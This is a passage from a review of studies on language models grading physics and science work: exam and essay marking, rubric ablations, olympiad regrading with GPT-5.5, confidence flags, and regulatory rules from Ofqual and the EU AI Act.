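| Grok 4.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
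| Average of the five | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The official solution reduced every model's error. The human markers' error was lower still, at 0.05, but that figure compares each marker with a majority that includes the marker's own vote. Individual markers differed from one another by roughly 0.10. With the official solution, most models were therefore closer to the human majority than one human marker was to another.

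The official solution mainly stopped the models from accepting wrong answers. Without it, all five gave full marks to 13 answers that the human markers had given zero. With it, only two such cases remained. In one of the 13, GPT-3.5 had to find the total force on the bottom of a swimming pool. It calculated the weight of the water, about 4.2 million newtons, but left out atmospheric pressure, which raises the answer to 28 million.

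The models still rejected some right answers when they were given the correct solution. The number of answers that all five models marked zero and the humans marked fully correct rose from 9 to 12. Asked how much longer a 100-metre pitch is than a 100-yard one, GPT-3.5 gave 9.361 yards, and the models rejected it although the textbook's 9.4 is the same number rounded. They also rejected reasonable estimates of how many books fit in a library. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that a written solution can make the model stricter about rejecting equivalent answers that are expressed differently. Chen and Wan left the reference solution out of their prompts for this reason.

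Disagreement among the five models predicted their errors well on these questions. Having a human mark the 20% of answers on which the models differed most would remove 59% of the total error. The link between disagreement and error was much weaker on the exam answers, and using disagreement to choose which plots to check worked no better than choosing at random.

### The false solution

The researchers made the false solutions by having DeepSeek-V3.2 alter each official answer in one of five ways: changing a number by a factor of ten, flipping a sign, replacing a zero with something else, switching the letter of a multiple-choice answer, or doubling the main value. The layout stayed the same, but the result had to be clearly different from the correct one.

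Errors rose to between 0.22 and 0.38 of the available marks. A grader who gave every answer full marks would have an error of 0.38, since the answers earned 62% on average. Three of the five models did barely better than that or no better.

The false solution mainly harmed the marking of good answers. Human markers gave full marks to 652 answers. The models deducted roughly 4% to 12% of the marks on these when given no solution or the official one, and 29% to 60% when given the false one. All five models gave zero to five entirely correct answers, including multi-step calculations and derivations.

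The false solution affected the ranking of answers less than the error, and a simple example shows how this could happen. Suppose 57 of 100 one-mark answers are right. A grader correctly gives 0 to the 43 wrong answers, but also gives 0 to 23 of the right ones because they don't match the false solution. Its error is 0.23, but its Spearman correlation with the correct marks is 0.62, because no wrong answer scores higher than a right one. A false solution mostly makes a grader too harsh in this way, which affects the rank correlation much less than the error.

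The mixture of question sizes probably also raised the correlation. If GPT-5.2's error of 0.38 had come entirely from denying the mark to correct answers on one-mark questions, the same arithmetic would give a correlation of about 0.42. The actual correlation was 0.64, as one might expect if longer questions earned more marks regardless of answer quality.

The models clearly compared students' work with the supplied solution, because correct answers lost so many marks when one number in that solution was changed. But a grader that compared only final answers would have rejected nearly all the correct ones, and the models still gave many of them credit. They may have worked out that the answer was right, or found that the student's working matched the unaltered parts of the false solution. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

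The models' instructions also depended on whether they had a solution. Without one, they had to assess scientific correctness, but with one they had to mark by comparing the response with it and be strict about what earned credit. They could reward a different correct method, but they weren't asked to question the solution itself. A conscientious human marker given the same instructions and a misprinted marking scheme might also have refused the marks, but the study didn't test this. The test shows that these models can't be relied on to catch a faulty marking scheme, not that they can't check physics.

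A further trial suggests that DeepSeek-V3.2 could do more checking than it did by default. When the researchers told it to reason step by step before giving a mark, its error with the false solution fell from 0.37 to 0.25. DeepSeek's separate reasoning model, which always works through a problem before replying, had a higher error of 0.39. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that it may have used its extra reasoning to compare answers more thoroughly with the false solution.

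*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), a later Durham study, found that a trusted answer helped models catch wrong conclusions, but found no evidence that it helped them find faulty reasoning behind right ones.

### Essays on which the human markers did not agree

The essays were about 300 words each, on subjects such as the dispute between Kuhn and Popper over how science progresses. Five experienced markers graded every script out of 100. The rank correlation between two markers averaged 0.054, and the single-grader ICC was 0.035. Two markers differed by 6.8 points on average on the same script, compared with about 6.9 points that would be expected between two marks picked at random from different scripts, given the overall spread of the marks.

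The models first marked the essays with no guidance and then with the notes on course content that the human markers had used. In a third condition, they also received sample essays from five scripts, chosen to cover the range from weak to strong, with the average human mark for each.

| Graders | Mean mark | Standard deviation | MAE | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models, no guidance | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
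| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Models, guidance and marked samples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |
| Human markers | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.8 | 0.05 |

For the models, the last two columns compare the average of all five with the average human mark. For the humans, they compare one marker with another.

With the marked samples, the individual models had errors of 3.0 to 5.9 points, less than the typical difference between two humans. But their rank correlations with the human average ranged from −0.02 to 0.11, and none was distinguishable from zero.

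The prompt accounts for most of the improvement. The sample essays in it had average human marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20. A model that learned nothing about essays from these samples could still learn that nearly every essay gets 12, 13 or 14.

Yeadon and colleagues don't report the error of a grader that gives every script the same mark, but it can be estimated roughly. Marks from single humans have a standard deviation of 6.1 points, and almost none of that variation comes from the scripts. Averaging five markers reduces it to about 3 points. In the samples, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles is 2 points out of 20, or 10 out of 100, which also suggests a standard deviation of about 3. If the averages are roughly normally distributed, giving every script the mean mark would produce an MAE of about 0.8 × 2.9, or 2.3 points.

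On that estimate, all five models did worse than a grader who had not read the scripts. Giving every script 64, the models' mean mark, would have produced an error of about 3.0, the same as the best model's. An MAE as low as 3 points on a 100-point scale therefore required no ability to tell a good essay from a bad one here.

These data can hardly distinguish a useless grader from a fairly good one, so they don't show that the models can't judge essays. Two humans who correlate at 0.054 make a very noisy reference, and averaging five of them helps only a little. A grader that perfectly predicted the verdict of a huge panel would be expected to correlate with this average at only 0.4 to 0.5, by the formula in the first section. With 55 scripts, the confidence interval for the models' average without guidance runs from −0.17 to 0.34.

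When DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the scripts repeatedly, two of its rankings typically correlated at more than 0.8, but their correlation with the human ranking averaged 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with it. The human markers gave human and AI essays almost identical average marks, whereas the models gave AI essays lower ones, so the stable ranking may partly reflect whether a human or an AI wrote the essays. It may also reflect differences in quality that the human markers missed. The study had no measure that could distinguish between these explanations.

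### Plots

The three models that could read images did far better on plots, where their rank correlations with the human markers were between 0.84 and 0.91. Gemini 3 Pro's error on the total for each submission, out of 70, was 4.2 points, within the range of 2.4 to 5.2 for pairs of humans. The task suits a checklist, since a good plot has labelled axes, units and a sensible scale. The models could also see the notebook behind the plot, while the human markers saw only the finished PDF.

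The mix of submissions also made the ranking easier. Students averaged 64.3 points out of 70, and AI models averaged 40.7. Given these means and the overall spread, a grader who could only tell the two groups apart would have a correlation of roughly 0.77 with the human totals. The grading models' correlations were higher, so they probably distinguished good plots from bad ones within each group, but the gap between the groups accounts for much of the agreement.

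### Marking without a mark scheme at University College London

*Using Large Language Models in Physics Education* (Donaldson, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) compared older models' marking with and without a mark scheme. The models marked three GPT-4o solutions to each of 18 university problems. Human markers gave no marks for a correct final value that GPT-4o had forced out of flawed steps.

The table gives Pearson's correlation with the human marks. The last column shows the percentage mark each model would be expected to give a solution that the humans marked zero, based on the regression line for marking without the scheme.

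| Grader | Correlation, with scheme | Correlation, without | Mark for a worthless solution, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 0.59 | 92% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.26 | 0.63 | 79% |
| o1 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 69% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.62 | 0.83 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 66% |
| o3-mini-high | 0.84 | 0.76 | 44% |

Without the mark scheme, all six models marked far too generously, but they partly kept the solutions in the right order. GPT-4o was the most extreme, with a trend line that ran from 92% for the worst solutions to 100% for the best, so almost every solution got close to full marks. An instructor could not use such marks as grades, although the small differences between them still correlated with the human marks at 0.59.

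Donaldson and colleagues say that marking became much less reliable without the scheme, and they dropped that condition from their later tests. In their figures, though, the correlation was higher without the scheme for four of the six models, and the average error barely changed or fell for some of them. They suggest that a long mark scheme may have overloaded certain models. They also put all three solutions to a problem into one prompt, so the first may have influenced the marks for the others. *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024), an earlier test of physics marking with and without a scheme, used the same arrangement.

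When newer models marked each solution separately with the scheme, correlations rose to between 0.81 and 0.92 and most of the over-marking disappeared. Both the models and the procedure had changed, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The Durham exam results are the better guide to how newer models mark without a scheme. In those exams, the models' marks were on average close to the examiners' across most of the scale.

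Partial credit was still a problem. On handwritten solutions, most of the newer models made almost no errors on perfect work but many more on imperfect work. In one case a student used 0.16 m for the distance between two plates instead of the given 0.15 m. Gemini 2.5 Flash treated this as a slip with a carried-forward error and gave four marks out of five, which many examiners would agree with, while the human marker gave one.

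### Which part of the rubric does the work

The London comparison removed the mark scheme's answer and its criteria for awarding points together. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) removed them one at a time. Six model configurations graded AI answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams, first with the full rubric, then with only the official answer where the exam board had published one, and then with neither.

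Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to the ICC between the graders, which was 0.88 with the full rubric and 0.89 with the answer key alone. Removing the key as well reduced the ICC to 0.63 and raised scores by 7% of full marks. Without it, the graders could still separate good and bad answers to a mathematics question, which they could solve for themselves, but they lost most of that ability on questions where they needed the key.

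No human marked these answers, so Lin's result concerns only how well the models agreed with each other. Because their agreement depended on the official answer and not on the criteria, they seem to have agreed more about which answers were right than about the quality of the reasoning. That may be all examiners want for short exam questions, but it would be a poor result for a rubric like Minnesota's, which is meant to score the working.

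### Criteria that a model writes for itself

A model could write its own grading criteria when they are laborious to write by hand. *Unveiling Scoring Processes* (Wu, Saraf and colleagues, University of Georgia, 2024) examined a model's criteria as well as its scores. The study used 12 middle-school science questions, mostly physics, in which students explained phenomena such as what happens to water molecules during heating. Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, wrote criteria for each question and then used them to sort 100 student responses into two or three levels.

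The researchers counted a Mixtral criterion as correct if a second language model judged it close enough in meaning to a human one. The F1 score in the table, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of Mixtral's criteria that matched a human criterion with the share of human criteria that Mixtral found.

| Criteria used for scoring | Match with human criteria (F1) | Correct levels |
|---|---|---|
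| None | – | 34.8% |
| Written by humans | 1.00 | 50.4% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing human criteria for one other question | 0.58 | 49.2% |
| Mixtral's, after seeing them for 11 other questions | 0.66 | 49.4% |
| The same, plus the human holistic rubric for this question | 0.75 | 54.6% |
| The same 11 questions, plus scored student responses | 0.35 | 48.4% |

Guessing between two or three equally common levels would be right between a third and half of the time. Mixtral without criteria was about that accurate, and it wasn't a usable grader even with the human criteria. It is a small model by current standards, so the absolute figures are mainly of historical interest.

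Giving Mixtral scored responses made its criteria much worse, because it began to list what good responses tended to mention. For the question about heating water, one criterion was that the student's model shows the kinetic energy of the molecules before and after heating. A student could meet it without saying that heating makes the molecules move faster, which was the point of the question. The University of Georgia's own account of the study describes a related problem, "over-inferring", in which the language model infers from a student's mention of a rise in temperature that the student knows what the particles do.

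With these keyword criteria, accuracy fell by only one percentage point, from 49.4% to 48.4%, while the match with human criteria nearly halved. Students who understand heating usually mention molecules and kinetic energy, so counting those words gives much the same scores as following the argument. This may not hold if students start writing for the grader, as Chen and Wan warned they might.

Wu and colleagues conclude that better criteria lead to more accurate scoring, and report a rank correlation of 0.94 between criteria quality and accuracy across the six rows of the table. But four of the six accuracies lie within two points of each other, and accuracy varied by around ten points from question to question. The clearest finding is that some criteria were better than none. The same caution applies to the 54.6%, which seems to show that Mixtral's criteria worked better than the human ones.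 Mixtral was also given a human rubric for the same question when it wrote its criteria.

*Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models given scored examples but no rubric marked too generously in a bioinformatics course. *Using Large Language Models for Automated Grading of Student Writing about Science* (2024) reports that GPT-4's average grades did not differ significantly from the instructor's, even when GPT-4 used a rubric it had written. Each average covered only ten students and does not show how GPT-4 ranked them. Newer models still miss many criteria when they write rubrics; the best method in *RubricBench* (2026) recovered only 54% of the human-written ones.

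## The Indian Physics Olympiad: regrading 520 handwritten submissions

India chooses the five students it sends to the International Physics Olympiad through a series of exams in which a few marks can decide who advances. In *Large Scale AI Grading of Handwritten Physics Assessments*, Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to regrade two of these exams and one university exam, 10,364 scanned pages in total, with the same rubrics as the human examiners. The model's marks produced the same team, but where an examiner had given partial credit, the model gave a different mark about two thirds of the time.

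### Three exams, graded twice

Between 40,000 and 50,000 students usually enter the Indian selection, and about 350 of them reach a written theory exam. About 35 to 40 of those go on to a camp, where the examiners pick the team. The study uses a written exam and a camp from different years.

| Exam | Students | Pages | Question parts per student | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written olympiad exam | 350 | 5,600 | 12 | Choosing students for the camp |
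| Selection camp | 26 | 4,164 | 73 | Choosing the team of five |
| University exam in quantum mechanics | 40 | 600 | 24 | Course grade |

Each camp candidate takes two theory papers, which count for 60% of the result, and three experimental ones. That makes 520 submissions in total.

The official scores are better checked than most reference scores. One examiner marked each question, a second checked the mark before release, and they settled any concerns. Students could also ask for a regrade or discuss their marks with the examiners. This should have removed most large mistakes. But because the second examiner was checking an existing mark, we can't tell how much two examiners marking independently would have differed.

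The researchers erased all visible marks and comments from the scans. They gave GPT-5.5 the questions, solutions and official rubrics, which already covered partial credit, common errors, alternative methods and carried-forward errors.

After the first round, the researchers studied where the grades disagreed with the official scores, rewrote the rubric for three question parts and revised the general instructions. In the second round, GPT-5.5 had to work through each submission page by page, say where it had found the evidence for each mark, and state how confident it was. It did not see the first-round marks. The three rewritten parts are worth only about 3.6% of the points, so most of the change in total scores must have come from the new general instructions or from chance differences between runs.

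### From total scores down to single marks

| What is compared with the official result | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of total scores | 0.91–0.97 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Camp: members of the team of five | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Written exam: students in the top 40 | 31 of 40 | 31 of 40 |
| Written exam: students in the top ten | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Quantum mechanics: same course grade | 26 of 40 | 34 of 40 |
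| All question parts: same mark | 63% | 70% |
| Parts with partial credit from the examiner: same mark | 25% | 33% |

The most striking result is that GPT-5.5 picked the right team of five from 26 candidates, although it ranked the five in a different order. There are 65,780 possible teams, so this was not luck. Still, it is a single selection. The second round and a run with the more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro produced the same five names, but from the same scripts. Pathak and colleagues also don't report how far the sixth candidate was behind the fifth. If the gap was wide, a much rougher grader could have found the team too.

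The written exam was a harder test of ranking. The camp takes 35 to 40 students, and choosing the top 40 by GPT-5.5's marks alone would have given nine places to different students.

In the second round, GPT-5.5 gave zero to 80% of the question parts that the examiners had marked zero, and full marks to 87% of those that had received full marks. When the examiners gave partial credit, GPT-5.5 also did so 86% of the time, but it gave the same amount only 33% of the time. When both gave partial credit, they differed by 0.72 marks on average, in exams that usually award marks in steps of 0.5.

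These percentages imply that partial-credit parts made up between a fifth and a third of all parts but carried 40% of the points. The 70% agreement on all parts therefore comes mostly from those that earned no credit or full credit.

### How errors cancel in the totals

Suppose GPT-5.5's mark for each of n parts differs from the official one by b on average, with a standard deviation of s, and that errors on different parts are independent. Then

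average error in the total = nb

standard deviation of the error in the total = s√n

The marks available grow in proportion to n. As a share of those marks, the random error shrinks as an exam gets longer, while the bias stays the same.

If each part is worth four marks and the grader makes a random error of one mark per part, the error in the total for the 12 parts of the written exam has a standard deviation of 3.5 marks out of 48, or 7.2%. For the 73 parts at the camp, it is 8.5 marks out of 292, or 2.9%. If the students' true totals have a standard deviation of 15% of the maximum, the grader's totals would correlate with them at 0.90 in the written exam and 0.98 at the camp, even though the grader is equally inaccurate on single parts in both.

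This helps explain why GPT-5.5 found the team but not the top ten in the written exam. The top ten are also a much smaller fraction of 350 students than the team is of 26, so their scores were probably closer together. In the second round, GPT-5.5's totals in the written exam were still off by an average of 4.8% of the maximum, which is easily enough to reorder students with similar scores.

The study's own figures show some cancellation. In the quantum mechanics exam, the mean absolute error was at least 9.8% of the available marks on single parts but only 3.8% on totals. In the written exam, which has half as many parts, the corresponding figures were at least 6.0% and 4.8%. (Small parts count as much as large ones in the averages for single parts, so cancellation may not account for the whole difference.)

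GPT-5.5 was also too generous in all four total-score comparisons in the first round, a bias that the correlations of above 0.9 don't reveal.

Errors that depend on a student's style are a bigger problem for a selection exam because they can add up. A grader that is too generous to fluent but empty explanations may give the students who write them a little extra credit on every part. The high correlations show that such effects were too small to change the overall ranking much, but they could still matter to students near a cutoff.

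### Too much credit for plausible work

The table shows GPT-5.5's average bias and mean absolute error for each type of question, as percentages of the marks available. A positive bias means GPT-5.5 gave more marks than the examiners did.

| Type of question part | Number | Bias, first round | Bias, second round | Error, first round | Error, second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual written reasoning | 706 | +13.3 | +4.3 | 16.6 | 10.7 |
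| Diagrams | 1,082 | +3.8 | +2.5 | 10.6 | 7.7 |
| Numerical answers | 1,978 | +4.7 | +0.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Derivations | 2,876 | +4.8 | +2.3 | 11.4 | 9.1 |
| Experimental data and graphs | 416 | +3.3 | +4.4 | 9.3 | 6.6 |

Both rounds had the largest errors on conceptual reasoning, where the score depends most directly on the quality of an explanation. In the first round, the bias and mean absolute error imply that about nine tenths of the total error on these parts came from marks that were too high.

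Pathak and colleagues describe several recurring causes of disagreement. GPT-5.5 sometimes gave partial credit to worthless answers because they contained plausible symbols, tables or parts of a diagram. It also gave too much credit for a correct-looking final answer when the reasoning had serious errors. The physics teaching assistants who graded the stone-on-a-string problem were also too generous, giving points for justifications the student never wrote.

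GPT-5.5 also had trouble with carried-forward errors. It sometimes identified an early mistake but then applied the rule for later steps differently from the examiner. In a few cases it awarded fractions of a mark that the rubric didn't allow. The researchers don't report how often each problem occurred, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

However, GPT-5.5 considered the working as well as the final answer. In one electrostatics question, a student derived the correct energy, Q₀²/(8πε₀) × (1/R₀ − 1/R), but left out a factor of two when copying it into the answer box. GPT-5.5 found the correct derivation on another page and gave full marks, as the examiner had.

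### Diagrams and experimental work

In the thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich, GPT-4's marks for drawings were unrelated to the assistants' marks. GPT-5.5 did much better on the Olympiad diagrams, where its marks correlated with the official ones at 0.84 in the first round and 0.89 in the second. It found sketches of a potential-energy curve that one student had drawn outside the answer box. It gave another student only limited credit because the sketch had the right endpoints but lacked the required double well.

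GPT-5.5 was less reliable when credit depended on a feature that the rubric left implicit. One camp question asked for a thermodynamic cycle on a graph of temperature against entropy, with half a point for the correct shape. GPT-5.5 gave the half point to sketches that had the right labels and arrows but curves that bent the wrong way, even though the model solution it was given included the correct drawing. The researchers then specified that two of the branches had to be vertical, the heating curve had to get steeper from left to right, and the four temperatures had to be in the right order. After that, GPT-5.5 stopped awarding the half point in the cases they had identified.

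Zammel, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Testing a Multimodal Large Language Model Grading Assistant*, used an image generator to distort correct graphs and had GPT-5.1 grade the results. One exercise asked for a velocity graph of a car that drives forward, stops for a few seconds and then reverses. A badly damaged version, with broken and branching lines and no clear zero on the velocity axis, got 10 out of 10. GPT-5.1's explanation placed the flat section at zero velocity, a detail that seems to have come from the exercise, since the image did not establish it. The average for 300 distorted versions was 8.16, and at least 16 scored below 6.

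The same study contains a good example of careful grading by a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. The model graded a position-time graph of the same journey, in which the line rose to a narrow peak and then fell. It gave full credit for the forward and backward motion but none for the stop, correctly explaining that a turning point is not a period of rest.

The study also shows that a rubric can look precise but be unclear. One item required a second derivative above 0.05, which the researchers meant as a tolerance for shaky drawing, but they gave the model no units or scale. GPT-6 Astra awarded one graph 2.5 of the item's 3 points, although it also wrote that nobody could measure the derivative from unnumbered axes.

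GPT-5.5's error on experimental data and graphs at the Indian camp, as a share of the available marks, was the smallest of any question type. In the second round, it matched the official mark on 56% of experimental parts, compared with 75% of theory parts, and was off by more than a point on 14%, compared with 6%. But the experimental parts were worth about ten marks each on average, and the theory parts fewer than three. When the researchers compared smaller components of the experimental parts, such as the data table or the fitted line, 77% of the marks were identical.

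In the harder cases, the examiner had to judge whether the data, the fitted line, the uncertainty and the conclusion supported one another. GPT-5.5 could usually detect that each of these was present, which is an easier task. This was the only question type it graded more generously in the second round.

### Rewriting the rubric for a quantum search diagram

The quantum mechanics exam had a three-point question about Grover's algorithm, which a quantum computer uses to search for a marked item x₀. The computer's state can be drawn as an arrow in a plane, with one axis for x₀ and the other, x₀⊥, for all the unmarked items together. Each step of the algorithm applies the oracle O, which flips the sign of the marked item's part of the state, and then the diffusion operator D, which reflects the state about its starting direction. The combined operation, G = DO, rotates the arrow by an angle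 2θ towards x₀. Students had to draw this rotation and describe it mathematically.

| Points | Original rubric | Rewritten rubric |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the diagram | Correct diagram with all symbols explained | 0.5 for labelling the axes x₀ and x₀⊥; 0.5 for showing a rotation by 2θ |
| 2 for the description | Detailed mathematical description of the Grover operator | 0.5 for defining x₀⊥; 0.5 for the action of O; 1 for the action of G |
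| Incomplete answers | The grader decides | Add the items earned |

One student drew a circuit instead of the rotation and described the oracle and diffusion steps in words. The official mark was 0.5. With the original rubric, GPT-5.5 gave 2 points, treating the circuit as a supporting diagram and the description as mostly correct. With the rewritten rubric, it gave 0.5 and listed the rotation and the mathematical action of O and G as missing.

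With the rewritten rubric, GPT-5.5 gave the official mark, but it's not obvious which item earned the half point. GPT-5.5 credited the student's general idea of oracle and diffusion, which none of the five items mentions. It may have awarded the half point for the action of O based on the student's description in words, although it commented that the mathematical action was missing. A correct score doesn't guarantee that the grader applied the items as written, even when they are explicit.

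Across all 40 students, the mean absolute error on this question fell from 1.1 to 0.4 marks. Exact agreement with the official marks rose from 15% to 45%, agreement within half a point from 35% to 80%, and the correlation from 0.70 to 0.82. Both versions give the same weight to the diagram and the description, so the improvement came from stating what each point was for.

The other large repair was to the rubric for an eight-point conceptual question about thermodynamics in the written exam. The new rubric named the physical criterion behind each option and limited the credit for unsupported conclusions. The researchers tested it only on 72 responses, where the error fell from 38% to 17% of the available marks. But they had picked these responses because GPT-5.5's first marks were far from the official ones. Some of those marks were probably far off by chance, so a second run with the old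 rubric would also have come closer. The test doesn't show whether the new rubric made marking worse on the other 278 responses.

Throughout the second round, the researchers tested the new instructions on the same scripts whose disagreements had prompted them, a weakness that Chen and Wan's rewritten rubrics shared. This matters most for the three rewritten parts, where the new wording may partly describe how these particular examiners had marked these answers. General instructions, such as grading page by page, are less likely to be tailored to the scripts. Errors also fell for every question type, which suggests that the improvement is real, but Pathak and colleagues want it confirmed on fresh scripts.

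### No second human grader

As in the Durham exams, no second person marked the scripts independently, so it is hard to say whether 70% exact agreement is good. The researchers cite the high ICCs among the instructors at Notre Dame, but those come from a single projectile problem. They suggest independently regrading a sample next.

Tonmoy, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) ran such a check on handwritten university exams, mostly in computer science, in *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education*. Two lecturers independently marked 291 rubric items that the course examiner had already marked. Depending on the pair, two markers gave the same mark on only 20% to 33% of the items, and their QWK averaged 0.55. Exact agreement was much harder to reach than in the Indian study because marks could be as fine as 0.05 points. Two markers were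 within one mark of each other about 85% of the time, on items worth at most four marks.

The best single model in that study matched the examiner exactly on 61% of items, with a QWK of 0.73. It had trained on 1,483 of the same examiner's marks, and before that training its QWK was 0.60, close to the human figure. Most of its advantage over the two lecturers therefore came from learning one person's habits rather than from better marking. The rewritten Indian rubrics may have had a similar but much smaller effect, since the researchers revised them by looking at where GPT-5.5's marks differed from the official ones.

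### Confidence flags

In the second round, GPT-5.5 labelled its confidence in each mark and could ask for human review. Its high-confidence marks were more accurate. In the written exam, the mean absolute error was 6.0% of the available marks for high-confidence parts and 17.0% for the others. In the camp's theory papers, the errors were 5.3% and 27.1%.

If examiners at the camp had accepted every high-confidence mark that had no review flag, 1,724 of the 1,898 question parts would have gone unchecked. The marks for 87 of these (5%), about three per candidate, differed from the official mark by more than a point.

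The 5% also has to be considered alongside the total number of large errors. The agreement figures for the camp imply that about 147 marks were off by more than a point, so the flags caught only about 60 of them, or two in five. The examiners would have found those 60 by checking the 174 flagged parts, compared with about 13 if they had checked 174 parts at random, so the flags are a good way to decide what to check first.

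Results for other models are similar. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) compared three ways of measuring confidence in seven models' grades for science answers, and reports that asking the model how confident it was worked best. Its stated confidence matched its accuracy more closely than a vote over repeated gradings did, and took a fifth of the computation. Even so, the model with the best-calibrated confidence had an average AUC of only 0.668, which means that a randomly chosen correct grade has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about two times in three. The ETH researchers' filter instead used item response theory to look for unusual patterns of scores.

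Pathak and colleagues conclude that AI is best used as a second reader or audit tool, with examiners in control. That could be valuable, since marking the written exam takes about 20 people two and a half days, often working more than 12 hours a day. But an AI reviewer can miss the same things as an AI grader. When Zammel and colleagues informally asked GPT-6 Astra to criticise the perfect score for the damaged velocity graph, it questioned the missing zero line but mentioned the broken and branching lines only after the researchers pointed them out.

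### What exam regulators allow

Ofqual, England's exam regulator, does not allow AI to be the only marker. *Using AI in marking* (2026), by two Ofqual staff, explains that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions, and that bias, inaccuracy and a lack of transparency could make AI marking unfair. *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work*, guidance from the awarding organisation Gateway Qualifications, traces the ban to Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking".

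*Principles of AI use in marking*, a working paper for the regulator by Joanna Williamson (2026), extends the restriction to AI as the primary marker. She writes that agreement with human marks is not enough to establish validity, and that a model's stated confidence doesn't necessarily reflect its accuracy. The more the AI influences the final result, the more evidence is needed, so using it as the sole marker requires more evidence than using it to check human marking. Ofqual supports research into such checks, which is close to what the Indian researchers recommend. *More ‘scrutiny’ of coursework plans to protect exams from AI* (Dyson, 2026) reported that Ofqual's head, Ian Bauckham, planned to say in a July 2026 speech that AI was "not actually as good as you might think" at marking.

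The European Union permits AI marking but regulates it. The AI Act classes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes" as high-risk, according to the Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). SwissCore's *AI Act takes effect on innovation and education* says such systems need good data governance, human oversight and registration in an EU database before anyone can use them. A system remains high-risk even if a teacher approves its marks, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard's summary of the draft guidelines.

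Whether an AI second reader falls under these rules probably depends on how examiners use it. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a page of examples, classes a system as high-risk if it proposes grades for exams that count towards a final evaluation. It exempts a tool that only looks for anomalies in a teacher's completed grading and leaves a person to investigate them. An AI that marks every script before the examiners decide is much like the high-risk system. One that only compares its marks with finished official ones is closer to the exempt tool, although that tool analyses a teacher's grading patterns and does not mark scripts.

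The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, sets 2 December 2027 as their starting date for exam marking. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

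## Olympiad benchmarks that grade the solutions of AI models

In India, examiners had marked every script before GPT-5.5 regraded it. Researchers who test AI models on olympiad papers usually have no examiners' marks, and they publish the automated grader's score as the result. They automate the grading mainly because there are so many solutions. One benchmark described below has 30 models attempt each of 360 problems eight times, which makes 86,400 solutions.

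### Six hundred solutions marked by people

In *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems*, Tschisgale, Maus and colleagues (2025) used only human markers. They took six mechanics problems from the German Physics Olympiad and generated 100 solutions to each, 20 with OpenAI's o1-preview and 80 with GPT-4o under four prompts. A graduate student marked all 600 solutions with the official schemes, which reward the setup and the choice of principles as well as the answer. An experienced physics teacher independently marked 60 of them, ten per problem.

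| Problem | Points available | Average gap between the markers | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helicopter on Mars | 10 | 15.2% | 1.5 |
| Rocket launches and satellites | 14 | 12.1% | 1.7 |
| Capsizing iceberg | 10 | 6.2% | 0.6 |
| Fall on an exoplanet | 5 | 6.0% | 0.3 |
| Insect hunting | 5 | 5.0% | 0.25 |
| Sled pulling | 4 | 4.5% | 0.2 |

The small gaps are limited evidence of accurate marking. On the exoplanet problem, 81 of the 100 solutions earned full marks. If the other 19 lost one or two points each, a marker who gave every solution full marks would have been off by 4% to 8% on average, about as much as the two human markers differed.

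On the helicopter problem, solutions most often lost a point for not stating how much gas the rotor pushes down per second. They needed this to derive how lift depends on atmospheric density and rotor speed, but the models tended to assume the result. Markers can easily disagree about whether an assumed result deserves credit, which may be why the gap was largest on this problem.

The two markers discussed their notable differences until they agreed. The graduate student then reviewed the other 540 solutions and revised their marks to match what the two had agreed. This probably made the final marks more consistent than the table suggests, but the researchers did not check by having the teacher mark a fresh sample.

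Under the official schemes, a solution with the right answer could still get a low mark. Some of o1-preview's lowest-scoring solutions to the insect problem had the correct result but used a low-speed approximation for a double Doppler shift without deriving it, so they earned very little of the credit for the derivation. When the researchers asked o1-preview where the formula came from, it gave a derivation that would have earned full credit. The low marks were fair for the written solutions but understated the model's ability.

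### Taking the higher of two scores

Those insect solutions would have earned full marks under the rule that Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *HIPHO*, use for their benchmark of 13 physics olympiad exams from 2024 and 2025. Their grader, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, helps to produce two scores. For the answer score, a program compares the final answer with the official one, and Gemini decides whether an answer that looks different is equivalent. For the step score, Gemini checks the solution against each criterion in the official marking scheme and replies with a number and no explanation. The benchmark then takes

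problem score = max(answer score, step score)

Yu and colleagues describe this as the convention of human graders, who give full credit for a correct answer and partial credit for good steps towards a wrong one. Scottish examiners give full credit for a bare "5.0 Ω", but the German olympiad scheme does not.

The block problem from the first section shows how the rule can hide mistakes. Suppose the question asks only how far the block slides, and the six-item checklist is the official scheme. One solver leaves the ½ out of the kinetic energy on the ramp but treats the floor correctly, and gets 1.6 m. Another leaves it out both times, writing mgh = mv² and then mv² = μmgd, and gets the correct 3.2 m because the two mistakes cancel.

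| Solution | Distance | Answer score | Step score | Problem score |
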